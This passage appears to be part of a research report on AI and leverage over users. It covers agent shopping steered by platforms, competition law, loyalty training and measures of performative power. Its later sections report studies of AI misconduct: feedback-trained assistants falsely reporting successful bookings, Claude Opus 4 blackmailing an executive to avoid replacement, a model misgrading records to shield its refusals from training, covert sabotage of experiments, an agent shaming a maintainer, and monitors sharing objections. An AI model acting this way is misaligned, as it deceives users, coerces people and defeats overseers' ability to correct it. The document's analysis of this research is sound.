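The legal scholar Roger Brownsword calls this kind of control *technological management*. According to his *Law, Technology and Society*, it aims "to replace the rules by controlling the practical options" that people have. For example, an airport can ban drones from its airspace and fine pilots who ignore the ban. If manufacturers instead program drones to stop at the boundary, the drones stay out whether or not their pilots respect the ban.

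People sometimes have good reasons to break a rule, and a court can decide afterwards whether they did. Technological management makes breaking the rule impossible, and someone who runs into the limit may never learn who set it or why. In *Technological management and the rule of law*, Brownsword (2016) asks whether the rule of law can apply to an environment run this way. AI providers are private regulators, and he notes in his book that openness and debate vary between public and private regulators.

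The leased car in Lazar's example has real counterparts. Some American dealers who lend to people with poor credit install starter interrupters in their cars, which let the lender prevent the engine from starting. In 2013, Erin Hayes of North Carolina tried to drive home from work and her car only beeped, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Late Payment?* (2018). She had forgotten a payment, and the lender had installed the device without her knowledge.

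The device gives the lender leverage even when the borrower is in the right. She can't drive during the dispute, so paying may be the quickest way to get her car running again, even if she owes nothing. The US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, alleged in a lawsuit that the company USASF wrongly disabled cars at least 7,500 times and sounded warning tones more than 71,000 times, when borrowers were not in default or were already discussing a payment.

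Some states require lenders to disclose devices that disable a car after late payments, or to provide a code that starts the car in an emergency, according to Route Fifty's *States Look at 'Kill Switches' Used to Disable Cars With Late Payments* (2018). The code gives the borrower back the use of the car when she most needs it. A manufacturer told Route Fifty that the devices can help borrowers by giving them time to agree on a payment plan before the lender repossesses the car.

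### When an agent does the shopping

A person who shops for herself deals only with the shop's environment. If an agent shops for her, she sees only what the agent returns, and the agent sees only what the platform shows it.

The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, tested how much an agent's answer leaves out by putting 550 shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini and logging which websites each one consulted and which it cited (*Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*, 2026). ChatGPT consulted Reddit for 87.4 per cent of the questions about what to buy but cited it in only 1.0 per cent of those answers, according to PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk*. The authority calls the results illustrative rather than conclusive, and leaving out a source doesn't necessarily mean steering the user. But a shopper who checked only the citations would not know that Reddit posts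 might have shaped her answer.

Suppose the translator asks an agent to buy the lightest laptop under $1,000. Several parties can steer the purchase before she sees a result:

| Step | What happens | Who can steer it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The agent turns her words into criteria | The provider, through the agent's instructions and questions |
| Choice of shop | The agent picks a marketplace | The provider, through its partnerships; the platform, by admitting or blocking the agent |
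| Search | The marketplace returns a ranked list | The platform, through its ranking; sellers, by paying for placement |
| Reading | The agent opens some of the listings | Sellers, through their descriptions; the platform, through badges and the timing of the full price |
| Decision | The agent picks a laptop | The provider, through the model's training and instructions |
| Report | The agent describes its choice | The provider, by limiting which alternatives it mentions |
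| Payment | The agent checks out | The platform, by preselecting extras; the user, if the agent asks for approval |

The translator has a say only at the beginning and the end. She can reject the laptop, but she can compare it only with the alternatives in the report. She isn't fully protected if only the provider or only the platform is honest. An honest provider's agent may report the best of a bad list, and an agent on an honest platform may pass over the best laptop on a good one. If she ends up with a poor laptop, she will struggle to work out which company to blame.

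### How far platforms can steer agents

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents resist steering by a platform. The researchers built nine imitation marketplaces for holiday lodging, groceries, second-hand goods and other trades, and gave agents requests such as finding the cheapest laptop that met certain requirements. In each task, exactly one product met every requirement and was also best on every preference, so the researchers could score each purchase without deciding how to weigh price against quality.

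Each task ran in two versions of a shop, with identical products, prices and facts. One version presented the products neutrally, while the other used eight steering mechanisms to favour a random set of products that never included the best one. None of the mechanisms involved a false statement about a product, and an agent could find every relevant fact before paying.

Across 52 tasks and five families of models, agents bought the best product 78.6 per cent of the time in the neutral shops and 17.3 per cent of the time in the steered ones. The researchers also switched on one mechanism at a time for GPT-5.6 Sol, set to low reasoning effort, in the general retail shop:

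| Mechanism | How it works | Bought the best product (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Neutral presentation | 100.0 |
| Sponsored placement | Paid products appear more prominently | 63.3 |
| Preferential ranking | Search puts the platform's favourites first | 75.0 |
| Drip pricing | Some required costs appear only later | 83.3 |
| Promotional framing | Discounts make a product look like a bargain | 90.0–98.3 |
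| Defaults and bundling | The shop preselects extras or upgrades | 90.0–98.3 |
| Scarcity and social proof | Messages stress low stock or popularity | 90.0–98.3 |
| Trust signals | Badges and reviews add credibility | 90.0–98.3 |
| Friction | Some choices take more steps | 90.0–98.3 |
| All eight | | 51.7 |

Sponsored placement alone caused most of the harm. In another test, the researchers moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top. Before the move, agents opened its page in 45 of 60 runs but never bought it. Afterwards, they opened it in all 60 and bought it in 48. Greater visibility can't explain most of that change, so the product's position must have affected how the agents judged it.

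Agents also added their own priorities. When a request gave two preferences equal weight, GPT-5.6 Sol usually treated the first one as more important. Of the products it inspected, it bought the one that was best on the first preference in 45 of 50 runs, and in 41 of 50 when the order of the preferences was reversed. A platform that can influence which quality an agent attends to first could exploit the same weakness.

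More capable models resisted steering better. In the steered retail shop, which had about 70 products per task, GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly 90.0 per cent of the time with high reasoning effort, up from 51.7 per cent. But in a shop with 2,112 products on 88 pages, the same model chose correctly in 90.0 per cent of neutral runs and in none of the 50 steered runs. In all 50, it stopped on the first page and bought an acceptable product.

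These results show that steering can work on capable agents, but not how much money shoppers would lose. In the main score, buying the second-best laptop counted as the same failure as buying a much worse one. Real platforms sometimes promote the best product, and they may not use all eight mechanisms together. Li and colleagues didn't have people shop in the same stores, so we can't tell whether people who delegate do worse than people who shop for themselves.

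Better search habits can undo much of the effect. The researchers had agents write down the user's requirements before browsing and gave them a tool to check, before paying, that they had searched enough and resolved any missing facts. In the large shop, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from zero to 80.0 per cent, while only advising it to do the same things raised it to 13.3 per cent. The procedure made runs about 2.6 times as long, which adds to computing costs.

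A user who escapes a provider's leverage by switching to a weaker agent of her own may become easier for shops to steer. Kapoor and colleagues want people to control their own agents, and small open models are the easiest to run at home. But one such model, Qwen3.5-27B, bought the best product in only 4.2 per cent of runs with the checking procedure, and in 22.9 per cent after extra training. GPT-5.6 Terra, a commercial model, reached 66.7 per cent on a slightly larger set of tasks.

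### When platforms and sellers learn the same trick

In CAVEAT, the researchers chose the steering mechanisms. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, asked whether platforms and sellers would discover them without being told. This study is a simulation throughout. Six sellers and one platform learned by trial and error over 20,000 rounds, while a formula stood in for the AI shopper. It scored each product as

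*perceived value* = α × *quality* − β × *price* + *bias*

where α and β are the weights on quality and price. The bias term gave extra points for a prominent position, a badge, a manipulative description or a flattering comparison with a decoy product.

Affonso based the bias on tests of real models. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 picked products from the top half of a page 77 per cent of the time. In another, being the first to make a proposal gave a seller 10 to 30 times as much advantage as being better did. The models in these tests are now several generations old.

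The outcome measure was consumer surplus, the quality of the chosen product minus its price. It averaged 0.303 when the platform ranked by quality and sellers didn't manipulate their descriptions. When only the platform learned, it began to sell prominent positions, and surplus fell by 27.0 per cent. When only the sellers learned, surplus rose by 9.6 per cent, because better sellers had higher margins and could spend more on their descriptions. When both sides learned, surplus fell by 37.1 per cent, more than the 17.4 per cent fall that the two separate effects add up to.

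The loss was larger because the platform's ranking decided which sellers could benefit from manipulation. Once a poor seller could buy the top position, a manipulative description there was worth far more. Affonso calls this *vertical tacit collusion*, in which companies at different levels of a market end up exploiting the same weakness without communicating. Competition authorities usually look for coordination, which is absent here.

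How far this applies to real markets depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that the simulated shopper never learns. The effect disappeared when Affonso removed the shopper's biases, and a provider whose agent kept buying bad products would have a reason to retrain it, at least if its users could tell. The second is that there is only one platform. The simulation is best read as a warning about markets where agents are predictable and shoppers have no other platform to use.

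### Will personal agents become gatekeepers?

A platform has leverage over shoppers partly because the sellers are there, and over sellers because the shoppers are there. Personal agents could take over that position. Colville (2026) makes this argument in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, and he and his colleagues develop it in the Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*.

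Since mid-2026, the largest AI companies have all released agents for consumers, and Colville argues that each wants its agent to become the single way people shop, read news and use public services. Google, Microsoft and Meta can build their agents into products that people already have. He lists 29 Google products tied to the company's assistant, including Android, Gmail and YouTube. If most people bought from most shops through a few agents, the agents' providers could charge sellers high commissions, favour the sellers that paid, and use what they knew about each user to set the price that user pays. He accepts that these dangers are smaller where users can easily switch agents.

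OpenAI, Google and Anthropic held more than 84 per cent of the market in May 2026, according to the Autorité de la concurrence. The authority found that building an agent has become fairly easy, but winning users for it remains hard because rivals come preinstalled in office software, phones and messaging apps.

But a provider with a large share of the agent market has little leverage over shops until many people buy through agents. According to the opinion, agents send under 5 per cent of the traffic to French shopping sites, though it forecasts nearly 25 per cent by 2030. Agents that complete purchases were not yet available in France when the authority published the opinion.

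*The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, a white paper from the US research centre ICLE, argues that regulators too readily assume AI will follow the path of earlier platforms. A social network becomes more useful as other people join, but an assistant's user gains little directly from its other users. ICLE adds that OpenAI and Anthropic could hardly have grown as they did against Google if data and size were decisive. Their growth is good evidence that newcomers can beat incumbents, but a few firms can still dominate a market after its leaders change.

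Agents may also widen people's choices by reaching sellers outside a platform. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) reports that Amazon's Shop Direct now shows more than 100 million products from over 400,000 outside merchants. Amazon's software can complete the purchase of tens of millions of these on the merchant's own site. However, Amazon still decides how to present these options to shoppers.

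More options don't always leave everyone better off. Guo and colleagues show this with a theoretical model in which shoppers pay too much attention to whichever difference stands out, price or quality. Suppose a shopper values three laptops at $1,000, $850 and $400. At first she sees only the best, priced at $700, and the worst, priced at $350. The best costs twice as much but is worth two and a half times as much to her, so its quality stands out. She buys it and gains $300.

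An assistant then correctly shows her the two best deals, the best laptop, now reduced to $680, and the middle one at $560. The best laptop is now 21 per cent more expensive but only 18 per cent more valuable, so its price stands out and she may switch to the middle one. If she does, she gains $290, less than before, even though the best laptop has become cheaper and the assistant ranked it first.

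An agent that bought the best laptop for the shopper would avoid this mistake. But prices in the model adjust to how agents choose, and the design the platform prefers can leave shoppers better or worse off than they would be without AI. Shoppers can gain in total even when some of them lose.

The two sides disagree mainly about how easily users will be able to switch agents and how freely agents will be able to move between platforms. A company can't easily lock in a user who can transfer her agent's memory to a rival and whose agent can use any online shop. But platforms may refuse to let agents in. Amazon has sued over Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, arguing that it puts users' data at risk. The Open Markets Institute wants a neutral body to set security standards for agents, so that platforms can't use safety as a pretext for keeping rivals out.

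### Training agents to be loyal

Open access helps a user only if the agent given access acts in her interests. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a loyal agent as one that withholds information an opponent could use against its user and doesn't let manipulative claims change its decisions. Ordinary training for honesty and helpfulness doesn't guarantee either behavior. When GPT-5.5 negotiated a rental for a tenant, it disclosed her budget. In tests of financial advice, it changed its recommendations in response to invented endorsements and false urgency.

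To teach discretion, the researchers had a second model read the agent's reply and try to work out the user's secrets. They then gave the agent a reward of

*R* = *U* − 0.5*L*

where *U* is how far the reply advanced the user's task and *L* is the share of her secrets that leaked, weighted by importance. Suppose a tenant has two secrets, her maximum rent, with a weight of 3, and her moving date, with a weight of 2. A reply that fully advances the task but gives away her maximum rent has *L* = 3/5, so it earns 0.7. The same progress with no leak earns 1. A refusal to say anything useful earns nothing, which discourages the agent from protecting her by staying silent.

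The agent also practised decisions in which somebody had added misleading material to the evidence. It earned the full reward only if it chose correctly and supported its choice with sources the user had authorised. In models with 8 billion parameters, training cut leakage by 31 to 44 percentage points and improved decision accuracy by up to 29 points. But the opponent didn't learn during training, and the tests came from the same benchmark as the training examples. A landlord's agent that adapts may find gaps that the training and tests missed.

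Loyalty training depends on agreement about whom the agent serves. A provider could train an agent never to reveal a tenant's budget to a landlord and still instruct it to favour landlords who pay the provider. The training can therefore weaken the leverage of platforms and sellers, but users need some other check on the provider.

### What the law covers now

The European Union's main tool is the Digital Markets Act, which places special duties on very large platforms known as gatekeepers. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to give rival AI services access to 11 Android features that its own services use. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, had called the case the first important test of whether the EU would stop one company from taking over AI services. Google has appealed, and its draft terms of access are due on 1 February 2027 (Bologa, 2026, *Europe Can Open Phones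 to Rival AI*).

Six of the features, including access to the microphone, camera and screen, must be open to any app without certification. For the other five, which include operating apps through simulated taps, Google may require apps to be certified, either by Google or by an approved independent body. Bologa points out that a user may understand why a new assistant requests access to her screen but be unable to judge whether it will keep the contents safe.

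The Act also gives users the right to uninstall a preinstalled agent that isn't essential to the phone, as *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?* explains. But the Act applies more easily to the owner of a phone's operating system than to the maker of an agent. ICLE notes that the Commission can designate a company as a gatekeeper for a standalone AI service only if the service fits an existing category, such as search engine or virtual assistant. The Android decision could therefore help an agent provider become powerful without placing the same duties on it as on the operating system's owner.

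General competition law can fill some of the gap. In January 2026, Meta shut rival chatbots out of WhatsApp's business service. It then offered them access for a fee, which the Commission found had the same practical effect as shutting them out. In June, the Commission ordered Meta to restore access while its investigation continues. The French opinion, which is only advisory, asks the industry to let users change agents "without any significant loss of information or functionality".

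Rules on manipulation mostly target deception or serious harm. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. That ban would not cover a system that steers a buyer to a slightly worse laptop. *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) proposes a rule that would not depend on proving harm. Sponsored virtual objects would have to glow or shimmer so that nobody mistakes them for real ones. Rosenberg expects augmented reality glasses to add such objects to the street, for example by showing a sports fan a virtual passer-by whose shirt advertises a nearby bar.

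Since May 2025, a US Federal Trade Commission rule has required sellers of event tickets and short-term lodging to show the full price from the start. This protects agents as well as people because it changes the page they both read. In CAVEAT, late-appearing costs alone led GPT-5.6 Terra to buy the wrong product in 35 of 60 runs. But the rule doesn't cover laptops, and sponsored placement, which steered agents most, is generally lawful if the platform labels it.

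## Do AI systems use leverage on their own initiative?

In most of the experiments described so far, including those on sponsored books and basic income, a person decided that the software should steer users. Li's model slanted its questions only when Li told it to. When a system steers users because its provider told it to, the remedy is to change the instruction or hold the provider to account.

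AI systems can also steer users without being told to. A provider may train an assistant on a measure, such as users' approval, that happens to rise when the assistant steers them. Or a system may use what it controls to pursue a goal of its own, such as staying in operation. Users may be unable to tell the cause. For example, an assistant that discourages a translator from trying a rival product could be following an instruction, repeating behavior that earned approval in training, or trying to avoid being replaced. The cause still matters, because changing the instructions does little to correct behavior that comes from training.

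### When training rewards steering

After training a language model on a large body of text, its developer trains it further on ratings of its replies, which makes replies like the highly rated ones more common. Paid reviewers supply many of these ratings, but users also supply them for free by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down. Suppose the translator asks for help with a contract clause. One reply gives her a finished version, and another explains the clause so that she can do the next one alone. If busy people prefer the finished version, training on their ratings will favour it and users will get less practice, even if nobody at the company intends this.

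Rewarding time spent in the app could be worse, because it would favour tactics like the parting hints De Freitas and colleagues tested.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small model that already had safety training and repeatedly retrained it on the conversations that its users, played by other models, rated best and worst. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error. The users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another, users who were tempted by something harmful, such as drug abuse, approved of encouragement, and the assistant learned to encourage them. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training.

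The researchers then made only some of the users reward bad advice. Background notes hinted that these users were gullible or relied too heavily on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2 per cent of users, the assistant learned to encourage them while advising everyone else properly. An auditor who sampled conversations at random would probably have seen little wrong.

This experiment shows that training can teach a system to exploit users' dependence. It doesn't show that training creates that dependence, because the researchers wrote it into the users' descriptions and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. Testing that would require following the same people for weeks to see whether they became less able to manage without the assistant. Williams and colleagues also designed the feedback to reward harm, and they defend it as realistic only for certain minorities of users.

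Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Having another model filter out bad conversations worked better, though subtler manipulation sometimes remained.

A provider may not be able to prevent this by first training a model to have good values. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) gave a model this kind of character training, using a short set of rules that included one against helping people do serious harm. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests that were disguised in a particular way. Halfway through this second stage, the model gave harmful answers to 60 per cent of such requests, compared with 82 per cent for a model without the character training. By the end, the two models' rates were about the same. In 92 per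 cent of its harmful answers, the model with the character training had reasoned that its rules didn't apply. The study didn't involve dependence, but it suggests that a rule against fostering dependence might not survive training that rewards a model for fostering it.

### Why many goals might favour power

Some researchers expect capable systems to seek power even if nobody rewards them for it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out a leading version of the argument, which concerns systems that plan using a good model of the world, including what they would gain from having power. Carlsmith defines power roughly as whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives, such as money, computing capacity or continuing to run. A planning system has a reason to acquire these things because they help with almost any goal. This claim is known as *instrumental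 convergence*.

Carlsmith suggests thinking of power as having more options. Suppose an agent's goals assign each possible outcome a random value between 0 and 1, and the agent always picks the best outcome it can reach. It can expect a value of 0.5 with one option, 0.75 with three, and 0.9 with nine. The agent gains from having more options whatever it happens to value.

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that this argument is about "power to", which one party can gain without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes rich, and her patients can also do more than before. The argument extends to "power over" people only if they have something the system can use, or are able to get in its way, and if controlling them works better than the alternatives.

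Carlsmith's example of a simulated game of hide-and-seek shows how this step can happen. OpenAI rewarded one team of AI players for staying hidden and the other for finding them. The hiders had no direct use for the game's ramps and were not rewarded for touching them, but they learned to lock the ramps away because the seekers could use them to get past the hiders' defences.

Bales gives two reasons why an AI might seek power over humans: to direct their work and to stop them from interfering, for instance by shutting it down. He points out that both reasons apply only to AIs in a middle range of capability. A weak system can't control people, and a very strong one may not need their work or be vulnerable to their interference. Even within that range, paying people may work better than forcing them, since people may fight back when forced.

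But as the translator's case shows, ordinary trade can create leverage without force. Carlsmith lists increasing people's reliance on a system among his examples of power-seeking, and a system that many people rely on is harder to withdraw. GPT-4o got a reprieve in August 2025 because users were attached to it, and the model didn't need to plan anything for that to happen. A system that could plan might recognise that users' reliance and attachment make it harder to withdraw.

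Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power would help with many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue it. He says he could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Anyone predicting catastrophe has to show that AI systems would want power enough to disempower humanity for it. Seeking leverage over one user requires a much weaker desire for power. Many people who would never rob a bank make themselves hard to replace at work, so Thorstad's objection is stronger against predictions that AI will disempower humanity than against the idea that an assistant might encourage reliance on itself.

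Thorstad also argues that language models understand moral limits. He told GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and explained why. This is some evidence that the model understood the limit, but a model that answers well in a chat may act differently when it has tools and a task to complete.

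### Blackmail in a simulated company

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether its models would use leverage against a person to avoid being replaced. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4 monitored email at a fictional company. The messages revealed that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the system down. In Dahl's terms, the secret was the base of the model's power, and a threat to reveal it was the means. This leverage came from access to the inbox, without which even a far more capable model would have had nothing to threaten him with.

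According to Anthropic's May 2025 safety report on the model, it attempted blackmail in 84 per cent of runs in which its replacement shared its values, and more often when the replacement did not. The Jerusalem Post reports rates of blackmail and similar misconduct as high as 96 per cent in Anthropic's tests, and similar behaviour in other developers' models.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that such behaviour came mostly from a gap in Anthropic's safety training, rather than from training that accidentally rewarded it. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. They think that when the model had to act inside a company, it fell back on patterns in the text it first learned from, including science fiction about AI that turns on people. In a related test, a model sabotaged research more often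 when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

If they are right, the model was continuing a familiar kind of story more than pursuing a stable goal of survival. That would make it less likely to scheme consistently across many settings, but the threat could still harm a real executive who received it.

### Did the scenario force the choice?

Anthropic built the scenario so that the model could either accept its replacement or use what it knew as leverage. Critics can fairly say that this is weak evidence of how an agent would act in a workplace where it could object openly or ask someone else to review the decision. The tests were also meant to persuade. Willison (2026) quotes on his blog a member of Anthropic's alignment team, who said the point was to have results to describe to policymakers that were "visceral enough to land with people".

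The 84 per cent figure therefore doesn't show how often blackmail would happen in practice. The result is still informative, because the model could have accepted its replacement and usually didn't. Similarly, a shop that tests a new employee by leaving cash out learns something if he takes it, but not how often its staff steal.

Later studies gave models more alternatives to using leverage. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) used a similar email scenario and counted compliance, refusal and raising concerns through legitimate channels as separate outcomes. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would misuse a position of trust even when they could openly decline the task.

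In one experiment, models read records in which another AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and judged whether that AI had followed the instruction. The correct answer was always no. When told that a correct answer would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 answered wrongly 74.4 per cent of the time. Its error rate fell to 3.3 per cent when it was told that a wrong answer would have that effect. When a correct answer would help remove refusals and the model had an explicit option to decline, it still answered wrongly 16.7 per cent of the time.

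This is better evidence of initiative than the blackmail test, because the records and correct answers stayed the same and only the stated consequence changed. Developers rely on such judgements, so the model was using control of information to influence training without being asked. It seems to have been trying to protect behaviour it treated as right. Models from other developers did this much less, but the researchers had picked subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so the comparison between developers isn't fair.

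At least one apparent case has also occurred outside a test. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code under a policy that requires human involvement. The agent then researched him and published a post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

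The person who ran the agent later came forward anonymously and denied having ordered or reviewed the post. The written description of the agent's personality included the line "Don't stand down". In a follow-up reproduced by the AI Incident Database (2026), Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that its operator directed it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. Shambaugh was not the agent's user, and he called the attack ineffectual. The agent could threaten his reputation, but it controlled little else that he needed.

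### What later tests found

Newer models seldom blackmail anyone in the original tests. Lynch and colleagues say that the safety reports Anthropic publishes with later Claude models, called system cards, show substantial progress. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the tests, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than some later Claude models. It may also have recognised the test. When researchers suppressed its internal signs of doing so, its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent.

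Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on examples of good behaviour reduced misconduct more when the examples included reasons. Training on thousands of cases in which an AI resisted temptation cut misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent, while cases in which the AI also explained its values cut it to about 3 per cent. Training on conversations in which the model advised people about their own ethical dilemmas worked at least as well with far less text. Because those conversations were nothing like the tests, the improvement is more likely to carry over to situations the researchers didn't think of.

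Lynch and colleagues also searched for new failures in 14 models from six developers. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic and found evidence that the company had overstated a safety result. It reported this to its managers, who told it to drop the matter, and the company's systems blocked its email to outside auditors. It then gave the evidence to a hesitant junior employee and told her that researchers elsewhere were relying on the false result. It also drafted the question she eventually posted to those researchers, although nobody in the simulation had suggested going outside the company.

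The assistant had some power over this employee because it found the evidence and chose when to tell her more. It had much less leverage than the blackmailer, since she could refuse without losing anything it controlled, and it told her she didn't have to risk her career. The researchers could not reliably count how often models coach people in this way, but they found that models themselves tried to send confidential material outside in 9 of 260 runs across 13 models.

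Almost all the secret sabotage came from one model. Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly altered an experiment it objected to in 11 of 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 did so in 1 of 20, and ten other models never did in 200 runs. Gemini also remarked in 12 of its runs that it might be in a test. The researchers were looking for failures and tailored the scenarios to particular models, so these figures show that such sabotage can happen but not how often it would in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) concluded that its models had no dangerous, coherent goals of their own, though they did misbehave in limited ways in particular contexts.

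Evidence on coercion between AI agents is weaker still. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) instructed agents to coerce and found small, inconsistent effects. The targets were other AI agents, not people.

Providers increasingly use AI to watch for misconduct by other AI systems. Lynch and colleagues point out that a research agent could sabotage work it objects to while the model reviewing the agent shares the objection and reports nothing to the people in charge. They observed these two behaviors separately, in different models.

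## How can leverage be measured?

Leverage is hard to measure because it concerns what a provider could do but usually hasn't done. A translator who has paid the same price for her AI assistant for two years can't tell from her bills how much more the provider could charge her. So researchers have measured things close to leverage: how far a company can move its users' behaviour, how much people can do, and what happens in their conversations with AI. These measures can give very different results for the same person.

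### How far a company can move people

Dahl measured power over one person as a change in the probability that he does something. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, apply a similar idea to a company and everyone who uses its software. *Performative power* is the largest average change in users' data that the company can cause through the actions open to it:

*P* = max over *f* of (1/*n*) Σ E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z_f*(*u*))]

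Here *z*(*u*) is some fact about user *u*, such as how long she watches a certain kind of video, and *z_f*(*u*) is the same fact if the company takes action *f*, such as introducing a new ranking. dist is the distance between the two, E averages over chance, and the sum covers all *n* users.

Suppose a video site has three users and can replace its current ranking with either of two others. The table shows how many minutes of news each user would watch per day under each ranking.

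| User | Now | Ranking A | Change under A | Ranking B | Change under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 16 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Ben | 20 | 20 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Cara | 30 | 18 | 12 | 30 | 0 |
| Average | 20 | 18 | 6 | 13 | 7 |

Ranking A changes each user's news viewing by 6 minutes on average and ranking B by 7, so the site's performative power is the larger figure, 7 minutes. Average viewing hardly changes under ranking A because Ana watches more news and Cara watches less. Measuring each person's change separately keeps the two from cancelling out.

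If the site could give each user her own ranking, it could use A for Cara and B for Ben, and the average change would rise to 11. Hardt and colleagues prove that, in their model, a company has the most power when it can personalise fully. An assistant that writes a separate answer for every user comes close to full personalisation.

Regulators could estimate performative power without first deciding which companies compete with each other, which is difficult when a service is free and serves several groups at once. But they would have to choose which effects to measure, because a site might have great power over which news people watch and very little over how they vote. Like Lazar's definition of power, this one doesn't depend on whether the power does any harm, so an assistant that persuaded everyone to floss would score highly.

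### Why competition can bring it to zero

A company's performative power depends on how much people would put up with to keep using its service. In a simple market model, Hardt and colleagues show that it can be at most

*P* ≤ 2*L*Δγ

where Δγ is how much more the service is worth to a user than her outside option, and *L* converts the cost of changing her behaviour into the distance being measured. Suppose a video maker gains 100 when a site recommends her and could get 85 elsewhere. She will spend up to 15 on changing her videos to suit the site's ranking. If she has nowhere else to go, she will spend up to 100. The 2 is there because the site may already have moved her 15 in one direction and could next move her 15 in the opposite direction.

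The limit of 15 equals the most a provider could extract in the earlier example. As in that example, greater capability raises the limit only when the alternative improves by less.

Competition can reduce performative power to zero, even with only two firms. Suppose two lenders offer identical loans and accept anyone whose credit score is above a minimum. Applicants can raise their scores with some effort, and they choose the lender that asks for less. Each lender can win customers by setting its minimum slightly below the other's, until both reach the lowest score at which lending doesn't lose money. At that point neither lender can change anyone's behaviour, however much people value a loan. If one raised its minimum, applicants would go to the other, and if it lowered its minimum, it would lose money. Economists call the equivalent result for prices Bertrand competition, in which two sellers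 of identical goods undercut each other until the price equals the cost. If the two firms colluded, they would have a monopoly's power.

In this model, applicants know both minimums and can choose freely, but people who use an assistant often know much less. Fewer than one in four readers noticed when an assistant openly promoted sponsored books, and someone who doesn't notice steering has no reason to switch. An equally good rival can therefore remove a provider's power to raise prices or add tedious requirements, but the provider keeps much of its power to influence users through how it frames information and what it leaves out.

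### Estimating it from experiments

Performative power is the largest effect a company could have, so the measured effect of any one action gives a lower bound on it. Hardt and colleagues suggest using studies of how clicks change when a platform swaps the top two items on a screen. If the swap changes what 10 per cent of people click on, the platform has at least that much power over clicks, provided that what one person sees doesn't affect what another does.

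The book experiment can be read in the same way. Telling the assistant to persuade people raised the share choosing a sponsored book by 34 percentage points over neutral chat, so the assistant's power over those readers' choices was at least that large. A small effect is less informative, because the provider may have stronger options. The eight-week covert campaign on basic income barely changed opinions, but arguing openly was a much stronger option for the same provider.

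Performative power also indicates how much a company could gain from steering. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes two ways a platform can predict people well. The platform can learn what they already like, or it can steer them towards habits that are easier to predict. These are hard to tell apart from outside, because a site that expects someone to like a video shows it prominently, which makes that person more likely to watch it. Hardt and colleagues prove that the limit on how much steering can improve a company's predictions is proportional to its performative power, so a company with very little of this power has little to gain from steering people instead of learning what they like.

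### How much people can still do

Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no plans to open a bottle. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use this example to introduce a measure of how prepared someone is to act. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv had proposed it in 2005. *Empowerment* is the channel capacity between a person's actions and the states she can later observe:

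empowerment = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S*)

*A* is her action, *S* is the later state, and *I* is their mutual information, or how much we learn about the state from knowing the action. The maximum covers every way she might choose her actions, so empowerment measures what she could do rather than what she does. If each action always has the same result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results she can tell apart.

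A woman in a locked room with four places to stand can bring about four different states, so her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If she has a key to a second room with four more places, her empowerment rises to log₂ 8, or 3 bits, even if she never opens the door. If both rooms are so dark that she can't tell where she is, it falls to zero.

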